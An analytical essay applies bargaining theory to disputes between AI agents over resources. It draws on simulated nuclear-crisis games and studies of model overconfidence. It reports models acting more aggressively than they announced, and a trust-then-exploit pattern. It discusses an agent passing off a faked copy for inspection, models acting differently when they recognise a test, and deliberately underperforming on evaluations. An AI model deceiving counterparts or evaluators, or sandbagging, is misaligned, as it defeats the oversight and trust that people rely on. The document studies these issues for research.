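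Agent 1 can also take a step that might start the contest. For example, it could file a suit that the court may rush to trial before the talks finish. Let r be the chance that the step leads to a lawsuit. If it doesn't, agent 2 treats agent 1 as resolved and agent 1 gets 0.50. The unresolved type then expects

r × 0.25 + (1 − r) × 0.50 = 0.50 − 0.25r

which is no more than the 0.40 it gets by doing nothing once r is at least 0.40. The resolved type expects 0.50 − 0.05r, which is more than 0.45 for any r below 1. The risk separates the types because a lawsuit hurts the unresolved type more, whereas a sunk payment hurts both equally.

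If the two types are equally common and r is 0.40, one dispute in five ends in court. This fits Fey and Ramsay's finding that resolve benefits an agent only where a contest is possible. The signal also works only if agent 1 cannot control the risk. If agent 1 could quietly withdraw the suit before trial, an unresolved agent would file one too. Agent 2 must also estimate the risk correctly. If it thought r was only 0.20, it would expect an unresolved agent to file, since filing would bring such an agent 0.45, and it would not treat the suit as proof of resolve.

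### When the size of a demand reveals resolve

Fearon's 1995 model implies that claims reveal nothing about resolve if making them has no direct consequences for the agent. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) found conditions under which such claims do reveal resolve. An agent that insists on a large share gives up the chance of a smaller share that its rival would have granted more readily. Only an agent that cares a lot about the difference between the two shares would take that risk.

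Trager's main example is the Gulf War. In February 1991, Iraq offered to withdraw from Kuwait within 21 days, but the United States demanded withdrawal within seven, which was too fast for Iraq to take its equipment. Iraq was unlikely to agree, so insisting made sense for the Americans only if they cared a great deal about weakening the Iraqi army. Trager argues that the Iraqis could therefore have concluded that the United States would fight rather than accept the slower timetable. The case can't isolate the effect of the demand, because the United States was also threatening a ground offensive, and Trager notes that governments always receive many signals at once.

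His basic model has two sides and three possible settlements. One side announces a demand, the other picks a settlement, and the first then accepts it or fights. Suppose the settlements give agent 1 a quarter, half or three quarters of the computing pool. The odds in a contest are even, and each agent is one of three versions:

- A cautious version, with a probability of 5%, has a cost of 0.25 and would accept a quarter of the pool.
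- A middle version, with a probability of 55%, has a cost of 0.05 and would fight rather than accept a quarter, but would accept half.
- A demanding version, with a probability of 40%, also has a cost of 0.05 but needs three quarters of the pool for its project. A smaller share is worth nothing to it, and three quarters is worth as much as the whole.

If agent 1 demands half, the cautious and middle versions of agent 2 agree. If agent 1 demands three quarters, only the cautious version agrees. Whenever agent 2 refuses, it offers a quarter.

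| Version of agent 1 | Payoff from demanding half | Payoff from demanding three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Middle | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Demanding | 0.45 | 0.48 |

If a larger demand carried no extra risk, every version of agent 1 would ask for three quarters. The cautious version asks for half because the larger demand would probably leave it with a quarter. The middle version also asks for half, and only the demanding version asks for three quarters. When agent 2 hears that demand, it becomes certain that agent 1 would fight rather than accept less. It previously put the probability at 40%.

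An agent that asks for half also reveals some weakness, because the probability that it is cautious rises from 5% to 8%. The agent accepts this to improve its chance of getting something. In this example, being able to announce a demand lowers the chance of a contest from 62% to 60%. The chance stays high because no settlement can satisfy two agents that each need three quarters. Trager proves that communication never makes war more likely in his model if the least resolved type is rare enough.

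Trager identifies two conditions for a free demand to convey information. Both sides must share the gain from avoiding a contest, and a larger demand must be less likely to succeed even when the other side believes the threat behind it. Fearon's 1995 model fails the first condition because the side that receives the threat makes a final offer, so an agent that admits to being less resolved gets only what fighting would have been worth to it. The example with the even split meets the first condition but fails the second, since agent 2 always gave 0.50 to an agent it believed to be resolved.

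The condition on risk can easily fail. If the cautious version of agent 2 had a probability of 20% and the middle version 40%, the middle version of agent 1 would expect 0.51 from demanding three quarters and still 0.48 from demanding half. It would then also demand three quarters, so agent 2 could no longer treat that demand as proof. Trager also finds that a free threat carries no information when agent 1 can only threaten or not and agent 2 can only give in or not, because agent 1 has no smaller concession to lose.

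Trager assumes that there may be no settlement both sides would accept, and concedes that this is controversial. He defends the assumption with the dispute over Czechoslovakia before the Second World War, when neither Britain nor Germany knew whether the other would accept a deal in which Germany took only the Sudetenland. He also shows that the result can hold when the prize is fully divisible and an acceptable deal always exists. In that version, the status quo changes only if both sides name the same division, so a large demand risks leaving it in place.

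The two firms can easily divide computing time, but a firm that needs a minimum number of servers for one large job may get almost nothing from a smaller share. A large demand could reveal that need, as long as the protocol lets both agents shape the settlement. It would not reveal legal costs, because in the example the version with a cost of 0.05 and the one with a cost of 0.25 both ask for half. Trager finds another possible equilibrium in which the middle version can be distinguished from the others, but he doubts that it describes many real disputes.

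### Letting a rival inspect a copy

An AI agent might be able to prove its resolve in ways that a state or a firm cannot. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, suggest that AGIs may be much better at disclosing private information. An AGI might reveal its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, or make copies of itself and let its counterpart inspect them until the counterpart was satisfied.

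Besides reading a copy of agent 1, agent 2 could put it through a simulated lawsuit with rising legal bills and see when it gave up. It could repeat the test thousands of times, with higher stakes or longer trials. In principle, this would show what agent 1 would do in cases and at stakes it had never faced. Germany could not run such a test in July 1914 to see whether Russia would fight.

However, the copy must be genuine. An unresolved agent 1 could train a version of itself to fight over everything and hand that over instead. This fraud is worthwhile if the training costs less than the 0.10 of the pool that agent 1 stands to gain. When a reader asked how an agent could tell a true copy from a fake, Clifton and colleagues agreed that ignoring such practical problems could lead them to overstate their case for optimism. They knew of no work on agents reading each other's code that explained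 how an agent could get enough evidence that the code it received was real. They had assumed that AGIs might solve this in ways people can't anticipate, but granted that AGIs might also find new ways to deceive each other.

A third party could help by running both agents on its own servers and certifying that the model inspected is the one negotiating. Agent 1's owner might still keep other versions elsewhere and switch to one after the settlement. The secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose would limit what leaves an inspection, but it wouldn't show that the copy inside was the agent that would later decide whether to fight. Even a genuine copy might recognise a test and act tougher than it would in a real dispute.

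Even a genuine copy may not have a utility function to show, because an agent built on a language model has no separate list of values that a rival could read. How long it fights depends on its training, its instructions, its budget, the conversation so far and whether its owner can overrule it. Agent 1 could therefore disclose its model completely while hiding an instruction to give up after the first bill. The agent may also not know its own limits, in which case a copy may not contain that information to disclose.

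Clifton and colleagues add that adopting tools for cooperation may put an agent at risk when several AI systems are competing for an early lead, and that credible disclosure may run into fundamental limits on computation. Inspection can also reveal an agent's secrets, so the agents that most need to prove their resolve may be the least willing to be inspected.

### Cheap copies and retraining

Costly signals may also work less well for AI agents. When a state risks its army to show resolve, it can't restore the soldiers it loses. If agent 1 exposes one running copy to a counterattack and has a thousand others, a 40% chance of losing that copy is weak evidence of its resolve. To send a convincing signal, agent 1 must risk something it can't replace, such as its owner's money or its claim to the pool.

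Retraining or replacing an agent can make an honest signal out of date. Agent 1 might prove this week that it would sue over half the pool, but its owner might replace it with a more cautious model next week. An owner could also train an agent to be more resolved. As with the deposit held by a third party, an unresolved firm would gain by making its threat to sue real, as long as agent 2 could see the change and the owner couldn't quickly reverse it.

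Copies can make an AI agent's resolve easier to judge because a rival can learn from how the same model behaved in other disputes. If many firms use one model to negotiate, there may be far more of these disputes than any state has ever fought. Most will be small, though, so the evidence is useful only if the model behaves the same way when the stakes are higher.

### Threats and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

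Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether language models carry out their threats as a conflict escalates. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Their options were 30 escalating steps, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne numbered the steps for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions. The models moved at the same time, and each could later compare the other's recent announcements with what the other had actually done.

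Strength was mostly not secret, because every turn the models received figures for both sides' forces, such as their own side's share of total conventional power (39%) and nuclear power (57%). According to their briefings, one state had high confidence in its intelligence about the other's technical capabilities but only moderate confidence about the other's intentions, while the second state's intelligence had significant gaps.

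In all but one scenario, the models were uncertain mainly about what the other side would do. The exception was modelled on the Berlin crises. Its general text described the conventional forces as evenly matched, but a separate briefing told one side that it was weaker and the other that it was stronger.

But resolve still affected who won, because territory moved towards whichever side chose the more aggressive action, and a large enough gain ended the game. So a model's willingness to go further changed its opponent's chance of winning, as it would in a price war but not in a lawsuit.

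| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the announcement | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible", all games | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| The same, games without a deadline | 46% | 43% | 31% |
| The same, games with a deadline | 47% | 67% | 23% |

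Claude mostly did what it announced at the lower steps of the ladder but not at the higher ones. In the highest range, which covers attacks on the other side's homeland and threats against its cities, 60% of its actions went further than announced, 40% matched and none fell short. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. He notes that Claude's opponents failed to adapt, even though they could see the pattern in their records.

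The scoring may make the change look sharper than it was. Payne counted an action as a match if it fell within 50 points of the announcement. Conventional steps are at most 10 points apart, so Claude could have gone four steps further than it announced and still matched. Most nuclear steps are at least 75 points apart, so going even one step further usually counted as a mismatch. If Payne used the same margin at every level, some of the difference comes from how the ladder's steps are spaced.

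He also grouped the results by what Claude did, not by what it had announced. A very aggressive action is unlikely to fall short of the announcement, because Claude could have announced few actions more aggressive than that. An opponent needs to know how often a mild announcement precedes a severe action, and these percentages don't give that figure. They do show that when Claude acted aggressively, it had often announced something milder.

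GPT-5.2 provides clearer evidence that past restraint may not last. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one, in which the side behind at the end would lose. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, which a random accident in the simulation turned into full nuclear war.

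Capability was little help to GPT-5.2 when the model wouldn't use it. Payne reports that in the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57% of the nuclear power and still lost to both rivals. Its opponents nevertheless rated its resolve as credible in 43% of their assessments in those games. The rating measured whether a model did what it said it would do, so a model that promised restraint and kept its promise could score well. Resolve can also mean willingness to bear costs, and a rival that confused the two meanings could take the same rating as a reason for caution or a reason to escalate.

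Threats had little visible effect. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents backed off on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude made 34, but their success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 29%. This fits the theory of cheap talk, but the evidence would be stronger if Payne had also reported how often opponents backed off without being threatened.

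Actions were also ambiguous, because each nuclear action carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it more severe, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and the opponents treated accidents as deliberate. An observer who judges an agent's resolve by its actions can therefore overestimate it.

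Believable threats did not reliably bring peace either. When Claude played against itself, both sides found each other credible, but they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, both sides also found each other credible, and the game ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but they show that two agents can be sure of each other's resolve and still escalate.

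On every turn, the models also rated how well they predicted opponents, judged opponents' honesty and reasoned about their own thinking. These ratings did not cover how much a model would endure, so they provide little direct evidence of its resolve. The written comments are more revealing. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened the other side's cities. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but had not used this to predict better. It kept underestimating its opponents, by an average of 43 points on the ladder, while Claude's forecasts had almost no average bias. A rival that read these comments would have learned about the models' doubts but not what they would do next.

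Payne warns that 21 games can reveal major patterns but can't support firm statistical conclusions about all of them. Claude's figures come from the 13 games it played, one of them against itself. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and the scenarios also differed in their stakes, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story. In several scenarios, the prompts told the models that backing down would look weak and invite further challenges. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which may reflect those prompts as much as the models' own dispositions.

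The models also had nothing of their own at stake, since the war was only a game and no owner suffered from a model's escalation. The version of Claude dated from May 2025, and the companies behind all three models have since released newer ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a current agent would act in a dispute over servers. The change in GPT-5.2 suggests that even a long record of one model's behaviour could mislead a rival once a deadline approached.

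## What AI systems know about their own capabilities

The theory so far has mostly assumed that agent 1 knows its own strength, so if it falsely claimed a 70% chance of winning, it must have been lying. In tests from 2025 and 2026, however, language models often misjudged their own abilities, usually by overestimating how often they would succeed. Researchers call this overconfidence and measure it as a model's predicted success rate minus its actual rate.

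### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates of its own success are well calibrated if they match its results on average, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the agent's ability to tell the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. An agent that succeeds half the time and gives every task a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

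An agent deciding whether to fight needs both. Suppose agent 1 has many disputes, each over a pool worth 1. Its rivals always offer it half, and a contest costs it 0.05. It would win 65% of the time in half of these disputes and 35% of the time in the other half. It fights whenever it estimates its chance of winning at more than 55%, because it then expects more from a contest than from the offer.

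| Agent 1's estimates in favourable and unfavourable disputes | Disputes it fights | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | None | 0.50 |
| 90% and 60% | All | 0.45 |
| 65% and 35% | Only the favourable ones | 0.55 |

An agent that gives estimates of 90% and 60% ranks its disputes correctly but overrates itself by 25 points. It fights them all and does worse than an agent that has no idea which disputes favour it and always says 50%. Subtracting 25 points from every estimate would correct the first agent's mistake and raise its payoff to 0.55, but no such correction can help the second.

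The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### Estimates made before the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They first asked each model how likely it was to solve the task in one attempt, warning that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the model attempt the task. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate.

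Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. Larger and newer models were not generally better on either measure. The Claude models improved on both as they became more capable, but most of them were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at distinguishing the two kinds of task.

Longer tasks gave similar results. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested two small models and one large one, GLM-5.2, on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a system or repairing code. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone. They then compared the average estimate with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder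 one. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, the gaps were 38 and 41 points. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B solved it in none. If these models were rivals, neither could tell from the other's honest estimate which was stronger.

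An agent's capability also depends partly on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. GLM-5.2's average score on the easier set ranged from 73% to 84% depending on the harness, and Qwen3.5-9B's ranged from 25% to 43%. A model given only the task description can't take this into account, but an owner who has tried several harnesses can.

### Estimates made during and after the work

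*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent judges its chances better once it has started, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually involve several files. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The estimating copy saw only the problem and the existing code in one condition, and the finished work in another. In a third condition, Kaddour and colleagues also told it to look for bugs.

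| Model | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures. The AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models, falling from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case the estimate rose from 45% to 82% once the reviewer saw the code, but the code failed.

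Looking for bugs lowered every model's estimates. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failures than on successes, which suggests the search found some real problems. GPT's fell by about the same amount on both, so the instruction made it more pessimistic but no better at telling its failures from its successes.

Kaddour and colleagues also had the second copy judge work in progress. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. But it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that used such estimates to decide when to abandon a lawsuit or a price war would abandon contests it would have won almost as readily as ones it would have lost.

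Barkan and colleagues had models estimate their own chance of success after every step on 499 software tasks. Claude's Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found overconfidence. Halfway through long tasks, average confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%.

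The two studies differ on whether confidence rises or falls during a task, perhaps because one measured the confidence of the agent doing the work and the other measured an observer's. Both found that progress through a task is a poor predictor of its outcome.

### Learning from failure when it costs money

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from losses. Each model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one programming task. A contract paid $1 for correct code, but the model lost $1 if the code failed. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts.

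Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from tasks that every model had solved and tasks that every model had failed. Each sequence had nine tasks, so there were 512 possible sequences of the two kinds, and they ran all of them. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. A model that perfectly predicted which tasks it could do would earn $0.50 per contract.

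GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts from the fifth one on, and earned more. The gain came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since it did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, even though it could not solve half the tasks. The instructions had told the models that past failures were a sign of overconfidence, so a model without that hint might learn less.

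The decisions themselves were roughly rational given the estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. Barkan and colleagues used these thresholds to work out how much each model disliked losing. Suppose a model is indifferent between accepting and declining when it puts its chance at 60%. If gaining a dollar is worth 1 to it and standing still is worth 0, the value u of losing a dollar must satisfy

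0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u = 0

so u is −1.5, and losing a dollar hurts one and a half times as much as gaining one helps. All the models were averse to risk in this way, which is why a small drop in confidence led them to decline many more contracts.

These models behaved like the agents in Fearon's model, except that their estimates of p, the probability of winning, were wrong. Their risk aversion would make them more willing to settle, which would offset some of the effect of their overconfidence. But the dollars were only numbers in a prompt, and a model whose instructions don't account for losses might take more risks.

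### Results from newer models

Some more recent models have remained overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving. They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved, unclear or badly worded. The model's estimates of its chances on the other 87 averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

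Its estimates were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems (24%) that it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70 (7%). An agent like this would be poor at judging whether to fight at all but fairly good at choosing which fight to pick. However, nine successes are too few to measure this precisely, and some of the problems were related.

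Letting the model choose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of winning every contest it could enter, but its estimates are noisy, so it puts its chance at 40% in half of them and 60% in the rest. Its estimates are right on average, but if it fights only when its estimate is 60%, it will win half its fights and look overconfident by 10 points. Real agents also choose their contests, so this effect would matter outside the experiment too, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points.

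In a preliminary study reported in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild computer programs and then score their own work out of 100. Hidden tests determined the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. On several runs, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s when its true score was below 50.

Claude Opus 5, on the other hand, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. An agent like this may settle for too little, but it is less likely to fight out of overconfidence. But on an especially hard program, it and Sol each guessed about 70% and scored 7% and 14.5%.

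Agents can also underrate their speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents mostly overestimated how long a task would take them. GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes for tasks it finished in 17.5. An agent racing to seize a resource could therefore give up when it would have won, even if it was overconfident about the quality of its work.

### Broken tests and missing opponents

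A model can look overconfident because the test is faulty. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If correct work fails on the broken tasks, the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study succeeded more often than their scores show.

If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and no model passed any of them, the success rates on the remaining 70 would be 50% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 31% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models' estimates after the work would still be too high by 23, 46 and 22 points, if they were equally confident on sound and broken tasks. The correction would be smaller if the models passed some broken tasks, and it could go the other way if some tests were too lenient. The audit could therefore explain much of the gap for GPT and Claude, but probably not all of it. It does not affect Khaitan and colleagues' result,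 because they counted a problem as solved only if a computer program had checked the proof.

None of these tests included an opponent, which is a more serious limitation. An agent's chance of winning depends on its rival's ability as well as its own, so an agent that overrates both equally may still get the odds right. If two copies of GPT-5.2-Codex each expected that both would complete 73% of the tasks in a contest, they would correctly conclude that the contest was even. If each overrated only itself, both could expect to win, and there might be no settlement that both would accept.

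Evidence on whether models overrate themselves relative to rivals is mixed. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to forecast working times for themselves and for "a frontier AI agent", each forecast slightly shorter times for itself. But when Kaddour and colleagues had models judge each other's code on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own work 23 points above Gemini's, and Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points above its own. GPT succeeded more often than Gemini in the main experiment, so both judges may have recognised the better code.

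The accuracy of a model's estimate also depends on how many attempts it gets. Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success on the easier set of command-line tasks at about 80% on average. It succeeded in 42% of single attempts, but when given 32 attempts at each task, it solved 85% of the tasks at least once. Its estimate would be far too high for a lawsuit, where it gets one try, but about right for a break-in that it could attempt 32 times without being caught.

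Overconfidence also makes it harder for an agent to feign weakness. Suppose an agent can complete 60% of the tasks in a test but believes it can complete 90%, and it wants to score 50%. It will deliberately fail four out of every nine tasks it thinks it can do, and will score 33%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for evaluators to detect.

### When outsiders know an agent better than it knows itself

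An outsider with a record of an agent's results can correct for its overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex gave after its work to its actual results, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to 1. This correction does not change the order of the estimates, so they still did little to distinguish the tasks the model completed from those it failed. It would also need to be redone if the tasks became harder or the owner changed the harness.

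Developers are well placed to make such corrections because they can run a model thousands of times under different conditions. An evaluator such as METR has less access but less reason to overstate the model's abilities. A rival may have records of earlier disputes, and if the agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, the rival can test that model directly.

A rival may not even need the agent's own record to estimate its capability. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well twelve language models could predict their own behaviour. One of the nine tests measured how well a model did in different subjects. Even when a model saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated at only 0.43 with its actual results. The average result of the other models correlated with them at 0.83.

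The other models' results were a better guide because language models tend to find the same subjects hard. Agent 2 could therefore learn a lot about agent 1's weak subjects by testing its own model. But these correlations measure only how well a prediction ranks the subjects, so agent 2 could not use them to work out which agent was stronger.

Most of Blandfort and Pawar's other tests measured conduct, such as whether a model lies under pressure. When they gave a model its own past results, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model given the same results, reached 0.28.

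Researchers still disagree about whether a model has knowledge of itself that others lack. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict each other's answers as well as their own, which suggests that they had no special access to themselves. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models have an advantage in modelling themselves, but that these experiments don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

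Outsiders need results to judge an agent's capability, because other models' opinions can share the same bias. In 87% of cases in Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models agreed before the work on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An agent may also know things that its record doesn't show. For example, agent 2 might know how often agent 1 usually wins, but not that agent 1 has just found a flaw in agent 2's servers that makes this contest different.

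This changes who holds the private information in bargaining. Suppose agent 1 wins a certain kind of contest either 30% or 70% of the time. Agent 1 considers both rates equally likely, and only agent 2 has the record showing which is correct. A contest reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

If the record shows 30%, agent 2 expects 0.65 from a contest, while agent 1 still expects 0.45. These are the same numbers as when agent 1 was hiding its own strength, so again no procedure can guarantee peace if agent 1 must rely on agent 2's report of what the record shows. Agent 1 can now also learn about itself from an offer. An offer of half the pool earlier revealed that agent 2 was weak, but here it would reveal that agent 1 is strong, and agent 1 would reject it.

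Agent 2 can avoid a contest by showing agent 1 the record, and it will want to if the record shows 30%. The unravelling argument therefore applies, and agent 1 would infer from silence that it is strong. But agent 2 might show only agent 1's failures, or a record that predates agent 1's latest model.

Even a complete and genuine record may not prevent a fight if agent 1 doesn't learn properly from it. The models in the contract experiment kept overrating themselves after seeing their own failures. If agent 1 saw a record of 30% and lowered its estimate only from 50% to 45%, it would still want 0.40 of the pool. Agent 2 would want 0.65. Together they would want more than the whole pool, so they would fight even though both had seen the full record.

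## What AI systems know about their own values and resolve

In the bargaining models, agent 1 knows its own resolve even if nobody else does. It knows whether a lawsuit would cost it 0.05 of the pool or 0.25, and its only difficulty is convincing agent 2. But an AI agent may not know how much it would endure, and this can happen in three ways.

The agent may have a fixed disposition that it can't detect. For example, it might always sue over an offer of 0.40 but predict, when asked beforehand, that it would settle. Its disposition may instead vary with the wording of the offer or the circumstances of the dispute, so no single prediction is always right. Or it may not have made the choice yet, perhaps because its owner will decide and hasn't thought about it.

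Testers could look for these differences by giving copies of the agent the same offer many times, worded either as "40% of the pool" or as "10 points less than an even split". These figures are invented.

| Why the agent doesn't know | Sues over "40% of the pool" | Sues over "10 points less" | What it could disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It can't see a settled disposition | 98% | 97% | That it would sue |
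| Its disposition varies with the wording | 10% | 95% | Both figures, and which wording applies |
| It has not made the choice | 52% | 49% | At most, that the odds are about even |

Testers could discover a settled disposition and show it to both agents. They could also disclose a disposition that varies, but as a list of conditions and responses instead of a single relative cost. Agent 2 can use that list only if it knows which conditions will hold.

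If agent 1 has not yet chosen whether to back down, it has no type for anyone to discover. Its even odds of backing down may come from the randomness with which a language model picks its words, in which case the odds are a stable fact. But if an owner will decide next month, testing the model can't reveal the decision. Agent 1 could still create a fact about its resolve by posting a bond that it loses if it backs down, though this would change its resolve rather than reveal it.

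### Whether leaders know if they would fight

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis defined a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations. He added that an actor "may not know how he will act under given conditions", but did not pursue the problem.

In a later article, *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83), Jervis stressed how sure leaders tend to be. He wrote that statesmen generally believe their own intentions are clear, especially when they don't want to expand, and so rarely look at their actions through an adversary's eyes. This doesn't contradict his earlier remark, since a leader can be confident about what he would do and still be wrong.

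In the same article, Jervis questioned whether resolve is a general trait. When the United States tried to rescue its hostages in Iran, the main harm it expected was a hostile reaction in the Third World. Jervis doubted that the attempt showed how it would act when the danger was a Soviet military response. He also pointed out that a retreat can make a state firmer. After evacuating Indochina, the United States was anxious to use force to free a captured ship, the *Mayaguez*, to show that it would still defend its other interests. Anyone who expected another retreat because of the evacuation, including an American official, would have been wrong.

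The United States may not have decided in advance whether it would fight for South Korea in 1950. According to *What Set Off the Korean Conflict of 1950?* (Petit, 2019), Stalin at first opposed North Korea's plan to invade because he thought the United States would feel obliged to intervene while its troops were still in the country. The United States began to withdraw them in June 1949, and Stalin came to doubt that it would fight for a small territory where its interests were not obviously at stake. In a 1950 speech, the American Secretary of State left South Korea off a list of allies. North Korea invaded that June, and the United States went to war.

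LibreTexts' *Misunderstanding Misperception Miscommunication*, a textbook chapter, treats the speech as a failure of communication that led North Korea and its sponsors to expect no American response. This explanation works best if the American government already knew it would fight, but then it had a strong reason to say so, because a clear warning might have prevented the invasion. It seems more likely that the withdrawal and the speech reflected what officials expected at the time, and that they chose differently once the invasion came. If so, an honest answer from Washington a few months earlier would have misled Stalin too. This isn't conclusive, because leaders who thought their intentions were obvious might also have given no warning.

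Even a government that has decided to fight may not know how long it will fight. Hitler expected Britain and France to go to war in September 1939 but doubted that they would keep fighting after Poland's defeat. Jervis thought it would have been extremely difficult to convince him otherwise, because the British and French would have had to show how they would behave a few years later under grave circumstances.

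### Whether models choose what they say they prefer

Researchers have tested whether language models have stable preferences, but not how long a model would keep up a dispute that harms its interests. Mazeika and others (2025) described outcomes to models, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. More capable models had stronger preferences and contradicted themselves less, according to the summary in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026).

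These were stated preferences, so the models didn't have to act on their answers. Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At the same output length, they picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. In the other two experiments, models chose which of two questions to answer and which of two professional assignments to begin.

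Wang and colleagues measured coherence by how often a model's choices were circular, as when it prefers settling to suing, suing to waiting and waiting to settling. An agent with circular preferences has no consistent ranking of its options to report. In this study too, more capable models made fewer circular choices and had stronger preferences, which suggests that they have more of a stable disposition to disclose.

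Many of the preferences had no obvious source in training. For example, as a group, the models were least inclined to choose professional assignments in real estate. A developer therefore can't identify its model's preferences just by listing what it trained the model to do.

However, an agent's preference for one task over another reveals little about its resolve, which is how much it would give up. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, tried to get models to do better work by appealing to the models' preferences, but found no reliable effect. This weakly suggests that a model can have a consistent preference and still do little extra to satisfy it.

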